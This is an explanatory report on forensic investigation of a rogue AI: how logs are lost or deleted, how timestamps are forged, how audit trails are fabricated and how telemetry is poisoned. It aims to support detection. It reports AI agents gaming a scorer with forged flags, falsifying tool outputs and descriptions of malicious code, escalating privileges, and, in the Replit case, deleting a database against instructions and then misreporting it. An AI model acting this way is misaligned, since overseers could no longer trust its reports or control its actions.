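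Researchers created 1,000 small files on an SSD and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them in its chips. The drives they studied had room for these copies because they contained 6 to 25 per cent more storage than advertised.

Wei and colleagues then tested 13 published methods for erasing a single file by overwriting it, and every method failed. In the worst run for each method, between about 4 and 75 per cent of the file remained on the SSD. The best runs left as little as 0.01 per cent, so the outcome was very unpredictable. The true amounts may have been higher, because they tested several methods on the same drive and one method could overwrite what another had left behind. Overwriting all the free space on a drive 100 times still left 79 to 87 per cent of the deleted data on the one SSD they tested this way.

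Erasing a whole drive worked better. Overwriting everything twice was usually enough, although one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. Eight of the 12 drives reported support for a standard built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check whether the command had worked. Only four of the other seven carried it out reliably, and one of the seven reported success but left all its data intact.

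An intruder who edits a log on an SSD may therefore leave the original version in the chips, where investigators could find it. The percentages are a poor guide to current drives, though, because the study is fifteen years old and operating systems now routinely report free space to the SSD, which can then clear it early. Many SSDs also encrypt everything they store, so data read from the chips is useless without the key. Investigators also need physical possession of the drive. A company can remove a drive from its own server, but a cloud customer generally can't remove one from the provider's, and much of the evidence about a rogue AI could be on rented storage.

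### Evidence that disappears without anyone hiding it

Cloud computing routinely destroys evidence, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Companies often start a virtual machine or container for one job and delete it when the job ends, sometimes within minutes. This erases its memory and any temporary local disk, including the logs, command history and temporary files they held. An investigator who arrives the next day may find as little evidence as after a deliberate wipe.

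After a machine is deleted, only the records kept outside it survive. The cloud provider may have a log of who created and deleted the machine, and the company may still have the image, which is the template it started from. Network records may show which other machines it exchanged data with. Together these can establish that the machine existed, how long it ran and what it was in contact with, but usually not what ran inside it. The July transcripts were so valuable partly because OpenAI recorded them using a mechanism outside the agents' containers.

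If a rogue AI worked on short-lived machines, many of its traces would disappear without it having to wipe them. Investigators can check whether a machine was deleted in the normal way. If the usual scheduling service deleted it at the usual time, the deletion is probably innocent. A deletion ten minutes early, by an account that has never deleted a machine before, deserves a closer look. This check requires a record of who ordered the deletion, and OpenAI's published timeline doesn't include that for the deletions it labelled "cleanup" on 19 July. The check also works poorly when deleting machines is part of the agent's job.

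Logs on permanent machines disappear too, because devices overwrite old entries to save space. Cisco Talos (2026), the network company Cisco's security research and response arm, found that some servers that check a whole network's passwords kept their security logs for only a few hours. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a security company's review of its own cases, reports that problems with how long companies keep their logs had doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls, some of which kept logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default. Responders can also destroy evidence by rebuilding a machine before copying its contents.

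Talos recommends keeping logs centrally for at least 90 days. *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* (2026) warns that even this may be too short, because some intruders stay for more than a year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 10.5 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted that long. With only 90 days of logs, investigators of such a case could have a complete record of the last three months but no record of how the intruder got in.

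### A login with five records

Suppose an AI agent is running on a build machine, a computer a company uses to assemble software. The agent has an employee's stolen password. At 02:14 it uses the password to log in from the build machine to a file server that holds model weights. It gains administrator access there, copies data and disconnects 17 minutes later. The login leaves five records on three systems, and the agent removes two of them before it disconnects.

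| System | Record | State |
|---|---|---|
| Identity server | 02:14:07, approved the employee's password for the file server | Intact |
| File server | Entry 5,120: 02:14:08, session opened for the employee's account from the build machine's address | Removed |
| File server | History of the commands typed during the session | Removed |
| File server | Entry 5,163: 02:31:40, session closed for the employee's account | Intact |
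| Internal firewall | 02:14:06 to 02:31:40, connection from the build machine to the file server, 40 gigabytes sent by the server | Intact |

The closing entry survives because the file server wrote it when the session ended, after the agent had finished deleting. Administrator access to the file server gave the agent no control over the other two systems.

Investigators can still prove from the identity server's record that someone used the employee's password to log in to the file server at 02:14, and the closing entry shows when the session ended. They can also prove that the file server's log is incomplete, because it records the end of the session but not the beginning, and it skips from entry 5,119 to entry 5,121. Deliberate removal is a much better explanation than a software fault. A fault could lose a single entry, but the missing entry is exactly the one investigators would expect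 from the identity server's record, and the command history is missing too.

The firewall's record connects the session to the build machine, because its times match the other records to within about a second and few other connections would have started and ended at the same moments. The traffic count shows that 40 gigabytes left the file server. If the weights file is about that size and nothing else on the server is, the agent probably stole the weights. But it could have sent many smaller files instead, and only the command history would have listed them.

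The remaining records can't show who was using the password. The employee could have done all of this. But if the employee's account had no administrator access, whoever removed entry 5,120 must have obtained that access some other way, and investigators can now search a 17-minute period for evidence of how.

Now suppose that the firewall keeps its logs for 24 hours and the investigation starts on the third day. Only two of the five records contained the build machine's address. The agent removed one, and the firewall has since overwritten the other. Investigators can still tell that someone logged in, but not from where. They have no particular reason to search the build machine, where the agent may still be running. If the file server had forwarded each log entry to the central store as it was written, entry 5,120 would have survived there with the address in it.

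### How often responders find logs missing

In the latest figures, for April to June 2026, Cisco Talos reported insufficient logging in 42 per cent of its incident response cases, up from 18 per cent in the previous quarter. Such a large rise in three months may be partly due to which clients happened to call. The figure combines logs that intruders deleted with logs that devices overwrote, that companies did not keep long enough or that nobody collected, and Talos gives no breakdown. In several cases, the gaps prevented responders from establishing how intruders had got in or how much data they had taken.

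Sophos examined 661 cases its teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Missing logs ranked second in its list of miscellaneous problems. The text gives no percentage for them, but it must lie between the 59 per cent of cases affected by the first problem and the 29 per cent affected by the third. The main cause was that the logs were simply unavailable. Sophos confirmed that intruders had stolen data in about half of its ransomware cases and suspected it in a further 4 per cent. It says a lack of firewall logs contributed to most of the uncertainty.

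The best recent figures on deliberate removal come from Mandiant's 2025 investigations, reported in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant recorded Indicator Removal in 24.8 per cent of them, and file deletion specifically in 15.5 per cent. Its responders spent more than 500,000 hours on these investigations. Mandiant classified the cases using the version of ATT&CK from before the April 2026 split, so later figures may not be directly comparable.

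In older Sophos figures that still circulate, logs were missing in nearly 42 per cent of cases, and criminals had disabled or wiped them in 82 per cent of those, or about 34 per cent of all cases. Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases* gives the figures correctly, but FutureCIO applied the 82 per cent to all attacks, which more than doubles the true share. Talos's 42 per cent matches Sophos's by coincidence, since the two companies counted different things in different years.

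Responders therefore seem to find deliberate removal in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and logs missing for any reason somewhat more often. Kroll's *Sophisticated Anti-Forensic Tactics and How To Spot Them* reports that another response company has seen anti-forensics increase, but gives no numbers. These counts leave out removal that responders missed, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

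The counts also cover attacks on ordinary companies by intruders who were, as far as anyone could tell, human. In Sophos's sample, 84 per cent of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. A large AI developer probably keeps better logs than most of them, but it also runs far more short-lived machines.

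## Changing timestamps

An intruder can mislead investigators by changing when events appear to have happened, without deleting any records. Computers attach timestamps to files and log entries, and investigators use them to put records from many machines into one sequence. *SoK Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* (2025), a review of the field, describes event reconstruction as recreating past events from digital artifacts so that examiners can draw conclusions about them.

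Investigators often need to know the order of events to interpret them. Suppose an operator gives an AI agent access to a folder of model weights at 10:05. If the agent opened the folder at 10:07, it used that access, but if it opened the folder at 10:03, it got in some other way, and investigators have to find out how. Changing the timestamp from 10:03 to 10:07 would make the unauthorized access look authorized.

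Responders also use timestamps to decide which period to search. They look mainly at what an intruder did after it got in, so if they put its arrival three hours too late, they leave three hours of connections unexamined. If the agent copied itself to a rented server during those hours, they may have no reason to check that server.

### Three ways to falsify time

An intruder can change the time stored with a file, the clock that later records use, or the order in which records reach the central store.

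Changing a file's stored timestamps takes the least access. Any account that can write to a file can usually change its main timestamps, so a rogue AI may not need administrator access to make its own files look as old as the files around them. Investigators who list everything created since the intrusion will then miss those files. But the change affects only the files the AI picks, and the logs still show when the AI was active.

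Changing a machine's clock normally takes administrator access. The times on all later records on that machine are then wrong by the same amount, so the records agree with one another but not with records on other machines. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) detect clock changes on Android phones by comparing times from the phone's own clock with times from an external source. A clock set backwards also shows up in any log that numbers its entries, because the first entry after the change will have an earlier time than the entry before it.

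An intruder with administrator access to the machine that forwards a log can also hold entries back or send them out of order, without changing the entries or the clock. An analyst who sorts by arrival time will get the wrong sequence, and an alert that looks for two events within ten minutes may never fire. If the central store keeps both the time of the event and the time of arrival, the delay is easy to see. A broken network connection causes the same delay, so investigators should check whether other machines on that network were late too.

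A long delay between an action and its result can mislead investigators even when nobody has tampered with delivery. In the July 2026 incident, Greenblatt and his colleagues traced one message on the agents' board to a background program that an agent had started many hours earlier. The message appeared about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. An investigator who checked only the transcripts covering the time the message appeared would not have found its author.

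### Several times for one file

NTFS, the standard Windows file system, makes stored times harder to forge because it keeps eight of them for each file, in two sets of four. Each set records when the file was created, last modified and last accessed, and when its entry in the file system's master table last changed. Programs can change the first set fairly freely, but according to Luh and Galhuber's *Timestamp patterns in Windows forensics*, normally only the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, alters the second. The kernel updates the second set in only a few situations, such as when someone renames or moves the file, so that set often still holds older times after a forgery.

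NTFS can also keep a change journal, which records the name of each changed file, the kind of change and the time. The journal doesn't store the old values, but it gives each entry a higher sequence number than the last, so investigators can see the order of changes even if the clock was wrong.

A separate transaction log, meant for crash recovery, does keep old values. *A computer forensic method for detecting timestamp forgery in NTFS* shows that some of its entries record a file's timestamps from both before and after a change, which is direct evidence of forgery. But the log is small and overwrites itself. Palmbach and Breitinger (2020), in *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability*, estimate that it covers two to three hours of normal use.

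### One file and its journal entry

Palmbach and Breitinger created four text files on a Windows 10 virtual machine and forged the timestamps on three of them, using a different tool for each. Their records for one of the forged files are a good example because the file's true history is known.

| Record | Time |
|---|---|
| The file's first set, all four times | 1 March, 18:31:58 |
| The file's second set, which the tool did not alter | 1 March, about 14:16 |
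| Shortcut that Windows made when someone opened the file | 1 March, 14:16:14 |
| Nearest login sessions | 1 March, 13:28 to 14:52; 2 March, 14:37 to 15:02 |
| Change journal: the file's properties changed | 2 March, 14:58:23 |
| Windows' record of the forgery tool running | 2 March, 14:58:23 |

An investigator who saw only the first set of timestamps would conclude that someone created the file at 18:31:58 on 1 March. But Windows made a shortcut to the file more than four hours earlier, so the file must already have existed. The second set also points to a creation time of about 14:16, and nobody was logged in at 18:31.

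This establishes that the first set of timestamps is wrong. The journal entry shows when it became wrong, because it records a change to the file's properties at 14:58:23 on 2 March. An ordinary change, such as marking the file read-only, would also have updated the file's own record of when its table entry last changed. That record still shows the previous evening, so whatever made the change also wrote a false time over it. The forgery tool ran in the same second, during a login session.

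So someone probably created and opened the file at about 14:16 on 1 March, logged in again at 14:37 the next day, and ran the tool at 14:58. This matches what the researchers did. Even if someone had also moved the clock, the journal's sequence number would put the change after the file's creation. These records can't identify who was at the keyboard, because a login session is tied only to an account.

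The researchers altered both sets of times on another of the three files. The change journal still exposed the forgery, though comparing the two sets would not have. The transaction log was less reliable and held the times from before and after the change for only one of the three files.

*NTFS forensics deep dive* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a journal entry and a mismatch between the file's two sets of timestamps as independent sources for the same event, with the record of the program running as a possible third. They are independent in that Windows writes them for different reasons, but they are on one disk and take their times from one clock, and the same administrator can tamper with all of them. Palmbach and Breitinger tried to remove each kind of evidence they had used and concluded that none of it could withstand a determined intruder. But deleting the change journal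 left new evidence, because Windows logged an event.

### How reliable detection is

In *Time for Truth* (2021), Galhuber and Luh tested seven forgery tools and their own script on NTFS. According to their later summary, they recognised the forgery in all cases but one and could often tell which tool had made it, because programs leave characteristic patterns in a file's eight timestamps. These patterns can even differ depending on whether someone copied a file with a keyboard shortcut or through a menu.

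That is a good result for known tools, but the summary gives no false-alarm rate. Palmbach and Breitinger's test can't be used to estimate one either, because it had only one untouched file for comparison. The rate matters because a computer holds so many files. If a rule wrongly flagged one file in a thousand, it would produce 500 false alarms on a machine with 500,000 files, where the intruder might have altered only three. *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation* (Oh, Lee and Hwang, 2024) compared the existing methods for NTFS and analysed their limitations. Detection tools are known to mistake normal file-system events for forgery.

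Odd timestamps can have many innocent causes. Palmbach and Breitinger ran an ordinary antivirus scan and found that it updated the last-accessed time of every test file. Copying a file can give the copy a creation time later than its last modification, and unpacking an archive can restore dates from years earlier. Galhuber and Luh found that some applications don't follow the usual rules for timestamps. A date of 1 January 1970 may be forged, but many systems count time from that date, so it may equally mean that a program never set the value. Times wrong by exactly one hour suggest a time-zone or daylight-saving error.

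Investigators should therefore look for an inconsistency that an innocent cause would not produce, such as a creation time later than when someone opened the file. A strange access time is weaker evidence because an antivirus scan can cause it.

A small experiment suggests why forgers tend to leave such inconsistencies. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering*, asked students on an advanced forensics course to play a suspect who had downloaded illegal pictures about a minute after receiving an email that made him aware they were illegal. Swapping the two events would make it look as if he hadn't known this when he downloaded them. The students had two weeks and administrator access to the running machine, and ten completed the task.

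All ten students left the time of one event alone and tried to change the time of the other. They started with the records of the email program or the browser, and only a few went on to those of the file system. Several worried about copies they couldn't reach, such as those on a mail server. Others noticed that databases number their entries, so a changed time could conflict with the order of the numbers. Every change also left new traces on the machine, which needed hiding too. Two students didn't try to hide these traces because they thought it would be "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely".

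The researchers wanted to learn why tampering is difficult, and they did not measure how many of the forgeries would have fooled an examiner. Their participants were a few students, some with little experience of Windows. An AI agent might know the file formats much better, but it would still have no access to the mail server, and its changes would still leave new traces.

Most of this research concerns Windows, which is a bigger gap for a case involving a rogue AI because AI agents usually work on Linux, as OpenAI's did in July. Ext4, a common Linux file system, keeps one set of four times for each file and has no equivalent of the NTFS change journal. An ordinary account can set a file's modification and access times to any value, but the operating system uses the system clock to record when the file's properties last changed. That record will usually show when the forgery happened, unless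 the intruder has administrator access. *Breaking Time* (2025), a study published by the SANS Institute, tests forgery on ext4 and two other file systems. It treats changing a file's times and changing the system clock as separate methods, with separate evidence to look for.

### A training task that required a false time

In an OpenAI training task with a mock social media site, an AI agent obtained administrator access to set a false time. The task required a post's "updated" time to read noon UTC on 22 April 2025. The agent explored its environment until it discovered that its browser was running with administrator privileges. It used the browser's privileges to give itself administrator access, then changed the post's time through a running process.

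OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent changed the post's stored time or the site's clock. If it changed the stored time, any log that the site kept would still show when the agent saved the post. If it changed the clock, the log would have the false time too, and an investigator would have to look for a sudden jump between entries. Either way, the agent's new administrator access would be a strong lead, since publishing a post doesn't normally require it.

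Although the task called for the false time, the example shows that an agent may go to considerable trouble to alter a timestamp when the ordinary interface doesn't allow it. Investigators shouldn't trust the time an application displays just because the application offers no way to edit it.

### Putting times on 1,300 transcripts

In the July incident, METR and Redwood's investigators had a different problem, because the transcripts they received gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Each transcript still showed the order of one agent's actions, but the investigators had to place all the transcripts on one timeline to work out which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it.

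The investigators started from entries where an agent learned the real time, for example by asking its machine for the date or receiving a web page with a current timestamp. Agents often got these readings through internet access they weren't supposed to have. The investigators then estimated the times in between by counting transcript entries. If an agent saw 14:00 and, twenty entries later, 14:10, the tenth entry would get 14:05. This treats every entry as taking equally long, so one slow command can make the estimates inaccurate.

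To check the method, they hid one known reading at a time and estimated it from the others. Across about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known readings tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches with many of them. Greenblatt warns that estimates in sparse stretches, or near the start or end of a run, may be off by hours.

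The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time at ten of them, and these readings were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. The sample is small, but this comparison is the only part of the check that used times from outside the transcripts.

Errors of this size hardly matter when tracing a technique that spread among agents over several days, but if two agents acted ten seconds apart, the estimates could easily put their actions in the wrong order.

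The method also depends on tool outputs, which some of the agents had learned to falsify. The investigators discarded time readings that conflicted with a transcript's start and end times or with the order of its entries. A false reading that was off by only twenty minutes might have passed that filter and shifted the estimates around it. These agents had no obvious reason to falsify times, since they were trying to fool a scorer about how they had captured a flag, but an agent that wanted to confuse a later investigation would have a reason to do so.

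OpenAI could retrieve exact times for the 20 actions, so its systems held at least some exact times. The investigators would not have needed to estimate any times if the transcripts had included one for every tool call, taken from a clock that the agents couldn't change.

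## Fabricated audit trails

Fabrication means creating a record of something that did not happen. It differs from deleting a true record and from giving a true record a false description, such as a forged timestamp on a real file.

An AI agent fabricates a record when it logs an event that never happened. Suppose an agent sends a copy of some model weights to a machine outside the company, then adds a log entry saying that a manager approved the transfer, when no manager did. Deleting the log entry for the transfer would instead remove a true record. Labeling the transfer "nightly backup" would describe a real event falsely, and anyone who checked where the data went could see that the label was wrong.

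Investigators can test a suspicious record by looking for other traces the event should have left, since real events usually leave several. For example, a real approval by a manager might leave a login, a notification email and a record of the page the manager opened. If the approval was fabricated, these traces will be missing unless the forger fabricated them too.

### What a convincing forgery needs

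A convincing forged record needs the correct fields and the kind of wording its supposed writer would use. Language models have made such records easy to produce, because a model can read a few hundred genuine tickets and write another in the same style. During the July 2026 incident, one agent considered writing a whole false transcript that showed a legitimate solution and left out the calculated flag. Greenblatt quotes its reasoning: "Our fake could be detailed enough."

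The forger also has to put the false record where investigators will look. That agent could create files in its own container, but OpenAI recorded the real transcripts elsewhere, so the agent could only hope that a scorer would pick up the wrong file. Other agents may not face this obstacle. Fortuna warns in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that if an agent can write to its own logs, they become "an untrusted witness". Fortuna also notes that many companies log only high-level status events from their agents. A false entry that reads "task completed" contains very few details that a forger could get wrong.

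Writing skill helps much less in making a forged audit trail agree with the records on other systems, and the forger may not know which other records exist.

Some records also include a value that only the genuine process should be able to produce, such as a keyed hash, which a program computes from the record and a secret key. A forger without the key can't compute the right hash, even if the rest of the record is convincing.

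ExploitGym's flags are keyed hashes that serve as proof of a break-in. One of the July agents suggested that the test used a default key, and another confirmed this by comparing a real flag with one calculated from that key. The agents could then calculate flags for break-ins that had never happened. If the key had been random and secret, they would have had to steal it first.

A digital signature serves the same purpose with two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The July agents began signing some of their messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Losey points out in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that a name displayed on the message board did not prove who had posted. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and the board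 held 429 signed messages. But nothing tied the first key posted under a name to the agent that normally used that name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The outside investigators traced messages back to transcripts before they trusted the names.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a record is true, because a forger with administrator access to the machine that holds the private key can probably sign a false one.

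### Planted letters in the Bhima Koregaon case

On 1 January 2018, critics and supporters of the Indian government clashed near the village of Bhima Koregaon. Police blamed a banned Maoist party and arrested several people that April. On the defendants' computers, police found files, including plans for an alleged plot to assassinate Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

A lawyer for one of the accused approached Arsenal Consulting, a forensic company in Massachusetts, which examined a copy of the disk from the activist Rona Wilson's laptop. According to The Wire, Arsenal concluded that an intruder had gained access to the laptop at least 22 months before Wilson's arrest and had placed at least ten incriminating letters on it.

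The intruder used NetWire, commercially available malware that, according to Firstpost, gave its operator full control of the computer. The intruder could therefore write files to the laptop, but the letters did not match its software. The Quint reports that several of the documents came from the 2010 and 2013 versions of Microsoft Word, while the newest version on the laptop was Word 2007.

That mismatch is fairly weak evidence on its own, because Wilson could have received the letters from someone with newer software. Arsenal also had to show how the letters had arrived. NetWire kept its operator's latest command at a fixed place in memory, where parts of earlier commands could remain. Windows sometimes saves memory to disk, for example when a computer hibernates. Arsenal's article *Forensic Analysis of the NetWire Stack* (Digital Forensics Magazine, 2023) explains that these fragments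 can show where and when an operator uploaded a file, and may contain part of the file. Arsenal concluded that NetWire had delivered the letters to a hidden folder "and not by other means".

*ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence* (2022), a study of the same intruder by the security company SentinelOne, reports that nearly identical evidence was created on several unrelated victims' computers within about 15 minutes. The owners are unlikely to have done that by coincidence.

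It is less certain who planted the files, and Arsenal named nobody. SentinelOne wrote in 2022 that the intruder's activity aligned sharply with Indian state interests, and WIRED's *Police Linked to Hacking Campaign to Frame Indian Activists* describes later SentinelOne findings that link the Pune City Police to the campaign. The Indian government disputes Arsenal's findings. Olson's *Forensic company finds planted documents on jailed Indian activists' computers* reports that outside experts checked Arsenal's work for the Washington Post and judged its conclusions valid.

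The intruder had nearly two years and full control of the laptop, and still left contradictions. But the case is weak evidence of how often forgers fail, because undetected forgeries can't be counted. Arsenal also had a full copy of the disk, on which the memory fragments had survived by luck.

In a court case over Craig Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin, his opponents alleged that someone had backdated a document that appeared to be from before 31 October 2007. They, too, cited a software version, that of the editor that had created the document. According to their court filing, which HackerNoon republished, the experts for both sides agreed that the document showed manipulation.

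### False accounts from a coding agent

In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. He had told the agent to make no changes. SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that the agent then fabricated reports and user data to cover up what it had done. It also told him that he could not restore the database, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin says the restore function did work.

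Made-up user data are fabrication in the strict sense. Fortune (2025) leaves open whether the agent also invented its statement about restoring the database or didn't know about the available options. Either way, recovering the data was enough to show Lemkin that the statement was false.

When Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence of what happened or why, because it came from the same agent that had made the false statements, and language models often agree with a user who accuses them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, which is much better evidence. The claim about fabricated data rests on Lemkin's account and the chat record he kept.

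Masad said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. That should make an accidental deletion less likely, but it won't stop an agent from writing a false report about its work. To catch a false report, users need a record of the agent's actions that the agent doesn't write.

### An innocuous label on a malicious change

The July 2026 agent that described a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics misdescribed a real event rather than fabricating one. It used stolen credentials to propose the change to a private Hugging Face code repository. Greenblatt reports that the title, the accompanying text and the short message stored with the change all made it look like a harmless network test. The text also asked people not to merge it into the main code. Another agent described a malicious configuration file as a test of file formats.

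An agent that can submit a change needs no further access to describe it falsely, and the false description may well get past a busy reviewer who reads only titles. But the repository stores the description with the change, so anyone who reads the code can compare them. The outside investigators also had the agent's transcript.

Even so, the AI model that first summarised this episode for the investigators did not clearly describe the agent's behaviour as deceptive. A second model suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators considered the behaviour plainly malicious and deceptive.

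### A server retired only on paper

Suppose responders discover that a rogue AI has been running on a rented virtual machine and order its retirement. By evening they have three records. According to the last entry in the server's log, it shut down at 16:00. According to a ticket, a technician confirmed the shutdown at 16:05, and according to a receipt, the deletion of the server's disks finished at 16:20.

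In fact the server is still running. The AI controls the company's automation account, which can close tickets, issue deletion receipts and send log entries to the central store. It used that account to write all three records.

Agreement among records from one source adds little evidence that they are true, and one account wrote all three of these. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder controls the account and falsifies whatever it writes, the chance that all three records are false is also about 1 per cent. If each record instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all three were false would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

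The responders therefore need records that the automation account can't write. The next morning they check four.

| Record | What retirement should produce | What responders find | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's bill | Hourly charges stop at 16:00 | Charges for every hour of the night | Provider's billing staff |
| Provider's network counts | No traffic from the server | 3 gigabytes sent overnight | Provider's network administrators |
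| Power meter on the physical machine | A fall from 5 kilowatts to 1 | Still 5 kilowatts | Data-centre staff |
| Host's inventory of virtual machines | Server absent | Server listed as running | Administrators of the physical machine |

Each result could have an innocent explanation. Some contracts require payment for a machine after it stops, and the provider may have given the server's network address to another customer. The power meter doesn't show which virtual machine is using the electricity. The inventory is the most direct evidence because it lists the server and its current state, but an intruder with administrator access to the physical machine could change it.

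These records aren't fully independent of one another either. If the provider calculates its bills from the inventory, an error in the inventory would also appear in the bills, so responders should count the two as roughly one source. The network counts and the power readings come from separate devices. A server that is still running explains all four results, whereas the innocent explanations would all have to be true at once.

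If all four had matched the ticket, responders could have been fairly confident that this server had stopped. Low power use would have been better evidence than a lack of network traffic, because a running AI can stay off the network but can't do much computing without electricity. However, an intruder who controlled the meter could send false readings. None of the four would have shown whether the AI had copied itself to another machine before 16:00.

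### When people dismiss genuine records

Once people know that an AI can forge records, anyone who dislikes a genuine record can call it a forgery. Legal scholars call this advantage for dishonest people the liar's dividend. For example, an employee who stole model weights could blame an agent, or a company could dismiss an embarrassing transcript as fake. Tired responders could also mistake a real sign of a running server for another false record.

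Arsenal's president, Mark Spencer, estimates that about 95 per cent of claims that someone forged or planted incriminating digital evidence are baseless, according to Olson. That is one examiner's impression, but it helps to explain why the Word versions on Wilson's laptop weren't enough. Suppose that 90 per cent of planted documents have a version mismatch, and so do 10 per cent of genuine ones, because people send each other files. Out of 1,000 claims of planting, 50 would be true, and 45 of those would involve a mismatch, as would 95 of the 950 baseless claims. So only 45 of the 140 claims with a mismatch, or about 32 per cent, would be true. Traces of malware delivering the particular file are much stronger evidence, because genuine documents should hardly ever have them.

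Craig Wright also suggested in court that a "bad actor" might have hacked his computer and planted forged documents, but the court rejected his account. Planting a document requires access at a particular time and usually leaves traces, so investigators can ask anyone who alleges it how it happened and then look for those traces.

A rogue AI could exploit these doubts by planting a few crude forgeries, so that people stop trusting the genuine records around them. There is no sign that the July agents tried this. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false tool calls, but the ones investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason to ignore all the transcripts. Losey also points out that records can prove innocence when an accusation is exaggerated, so people who throw out the whole set may lose the evidence that would clear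 them.

Investigators can often discard the doubtful part of a record and keep the rest. When Arsenal examined a computer from the Turkish news site Odatv, it suspected tampering and could not rely on the dates. *Applying Anchors in Relative Time*, in Digital Forensics Magazine, describes how Arsenal used traces of Windows starting up and shutting down as fixed points to put other events in order without trusting the clock.

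## Poisoned telemetry and misled AI investigators

A genuine, unaltered log entry can still mislead whoever reads it. Telemetry poisoning means feeding false or misleading data into telemetry so that the people or programs reading it reach a wrong conclusion. Deleting or editing a log requires write access to it, but poisoning often requires only the ability to do things that a system records. For example, when a web server records a failed request, it usually copies part of the request into the log, so the sender can choose some of the log's words without having an account on the machine.

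### Flooding analysts with alerts

Security teams already get many false alerts. In a 2023 conference poster, Goyal, Han and colleagues wrote that many tools for tracing intrusions "face an onslaught of false positive alerts" from fixed rules. An intruder can cause more by doing many harmless things that match the rules. Suppose a team can examine 200 alerts a day and normally gets 150, one of which points to the real intrusion. If the intruder sets off another 2,850 and the team picks alerts at random, its chance of examining the real one that day falls from 100 per cent to about 7 per cent. Sorting by severity helps only if the false alerts look less serious than the real one.

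A flood of alerts doesn't remove any records, so the real alert is still in the central store. Investigators can group the others by the account or machine that caused them and treat each group as one event. A faulty program can cause the same kind of burst, but it's still worth checking what else happened during those hours.

Large logs pose a different problem for an AI analyst, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Breitinger and colleagues warn that software may cut off whatever doesn't fit without warning, and that models recall less from long inputs even when they fit. An AI analyst's report on a log may therefore cover only the first part of it. Investigators can detect a cut-off by comparing the number of entries the model received with the number in the stored log.

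### Shifting what counts as normal

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from past telemetry and flags departures from it. Many detectors keep learning, because normal activity changes as a company grows, and an intruder can exploit this by changing its behaviour slowly. Suppose a server sends out 10 gigabytes a day, and the detector raises an alert when a day's total is more than 50 per cent above the average of the previous 30 days. A sudden jump to 40 gigabytes would trigger an alert. If the traffic instead grows by 2 per cent a day, no day is more than about 34 per cent above that average, so the server reaches 40 gigabytes after 70 days without an alert.

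An investigator can still find the change by comparing this week's telemetry with telemetry from three months ago and seeing that traffic has quadrupled. A company that keeps only 30 days of telemetry can't make this comparison. Legitimate growth can look the same, so the investigator also has to find out where the extra data went.

False data can also change what a system learns. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked. An adversary reports false failures for secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests comparing the events that users' machines sent with those that arrived, looking for a single source behind most of the bad results, and checking whether anyone has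 changed the definition of success. Because the example is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often these checks would work.

### Imitating normal activity

An intruder can also make its activity look normal without changing the baseline the detector compares it with. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, the full paper behind the 2023 poster, tested this on five detectors that read provenance graphs. In a provenance graph, the points are a computer's programs, files and network connections, and each link is an event, such as a program reading a file. The detectors turn the graph into a numerical summary and raise an alert if it differs too much from the summaries of graphs recorded during normal use.

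The researchers took more than 100 graphs of attacks and added ordinary-looking activity without changing the attacks themselves. All five detectors then classified every attack as normal. In the case that needed the least added activity on one dataset, the addition was only 3 per cent of the size of an average normal graph. But the researchers knew a good deal about the detectors. They also ran a live demonstration against three of them, and when the attacker couldn't read the victim's logs, it succeeded only partially against one. At least two of the five detectors were the researchers' own versions, because they couldn't get one original to run and another was proprietary.

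Newer detectors seem to resist this attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) repeated it with the released code and found it largely ineffective against detectors that evaluate individual programs or events, because the malicious program's own actions stay the same however much ordinary activity surrounds them. *ProvAgent* (2026), a detector that learns how each identity on a system normally behaves, also reports stable results. But Goyal and colleagues had already found that camouflage made for one detector often failed against a detector of a different design. The newer tests used the 2023 camouflage, so they don't show how well the detectors would resist an attacker who had studied them.

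Camouflage is less serious for an investigator working after the event than these results suggest, because the attack is still in the record. Someone who already knows of one malicious file can follow the links from it through the graph, since the added activity doesn't remove them. However, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### False diagnoses in system logs

Language models can read telemetry directly, but they receive instructions and data in the same form and may confuse the two. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model will read so that the model follows it as an instruction.

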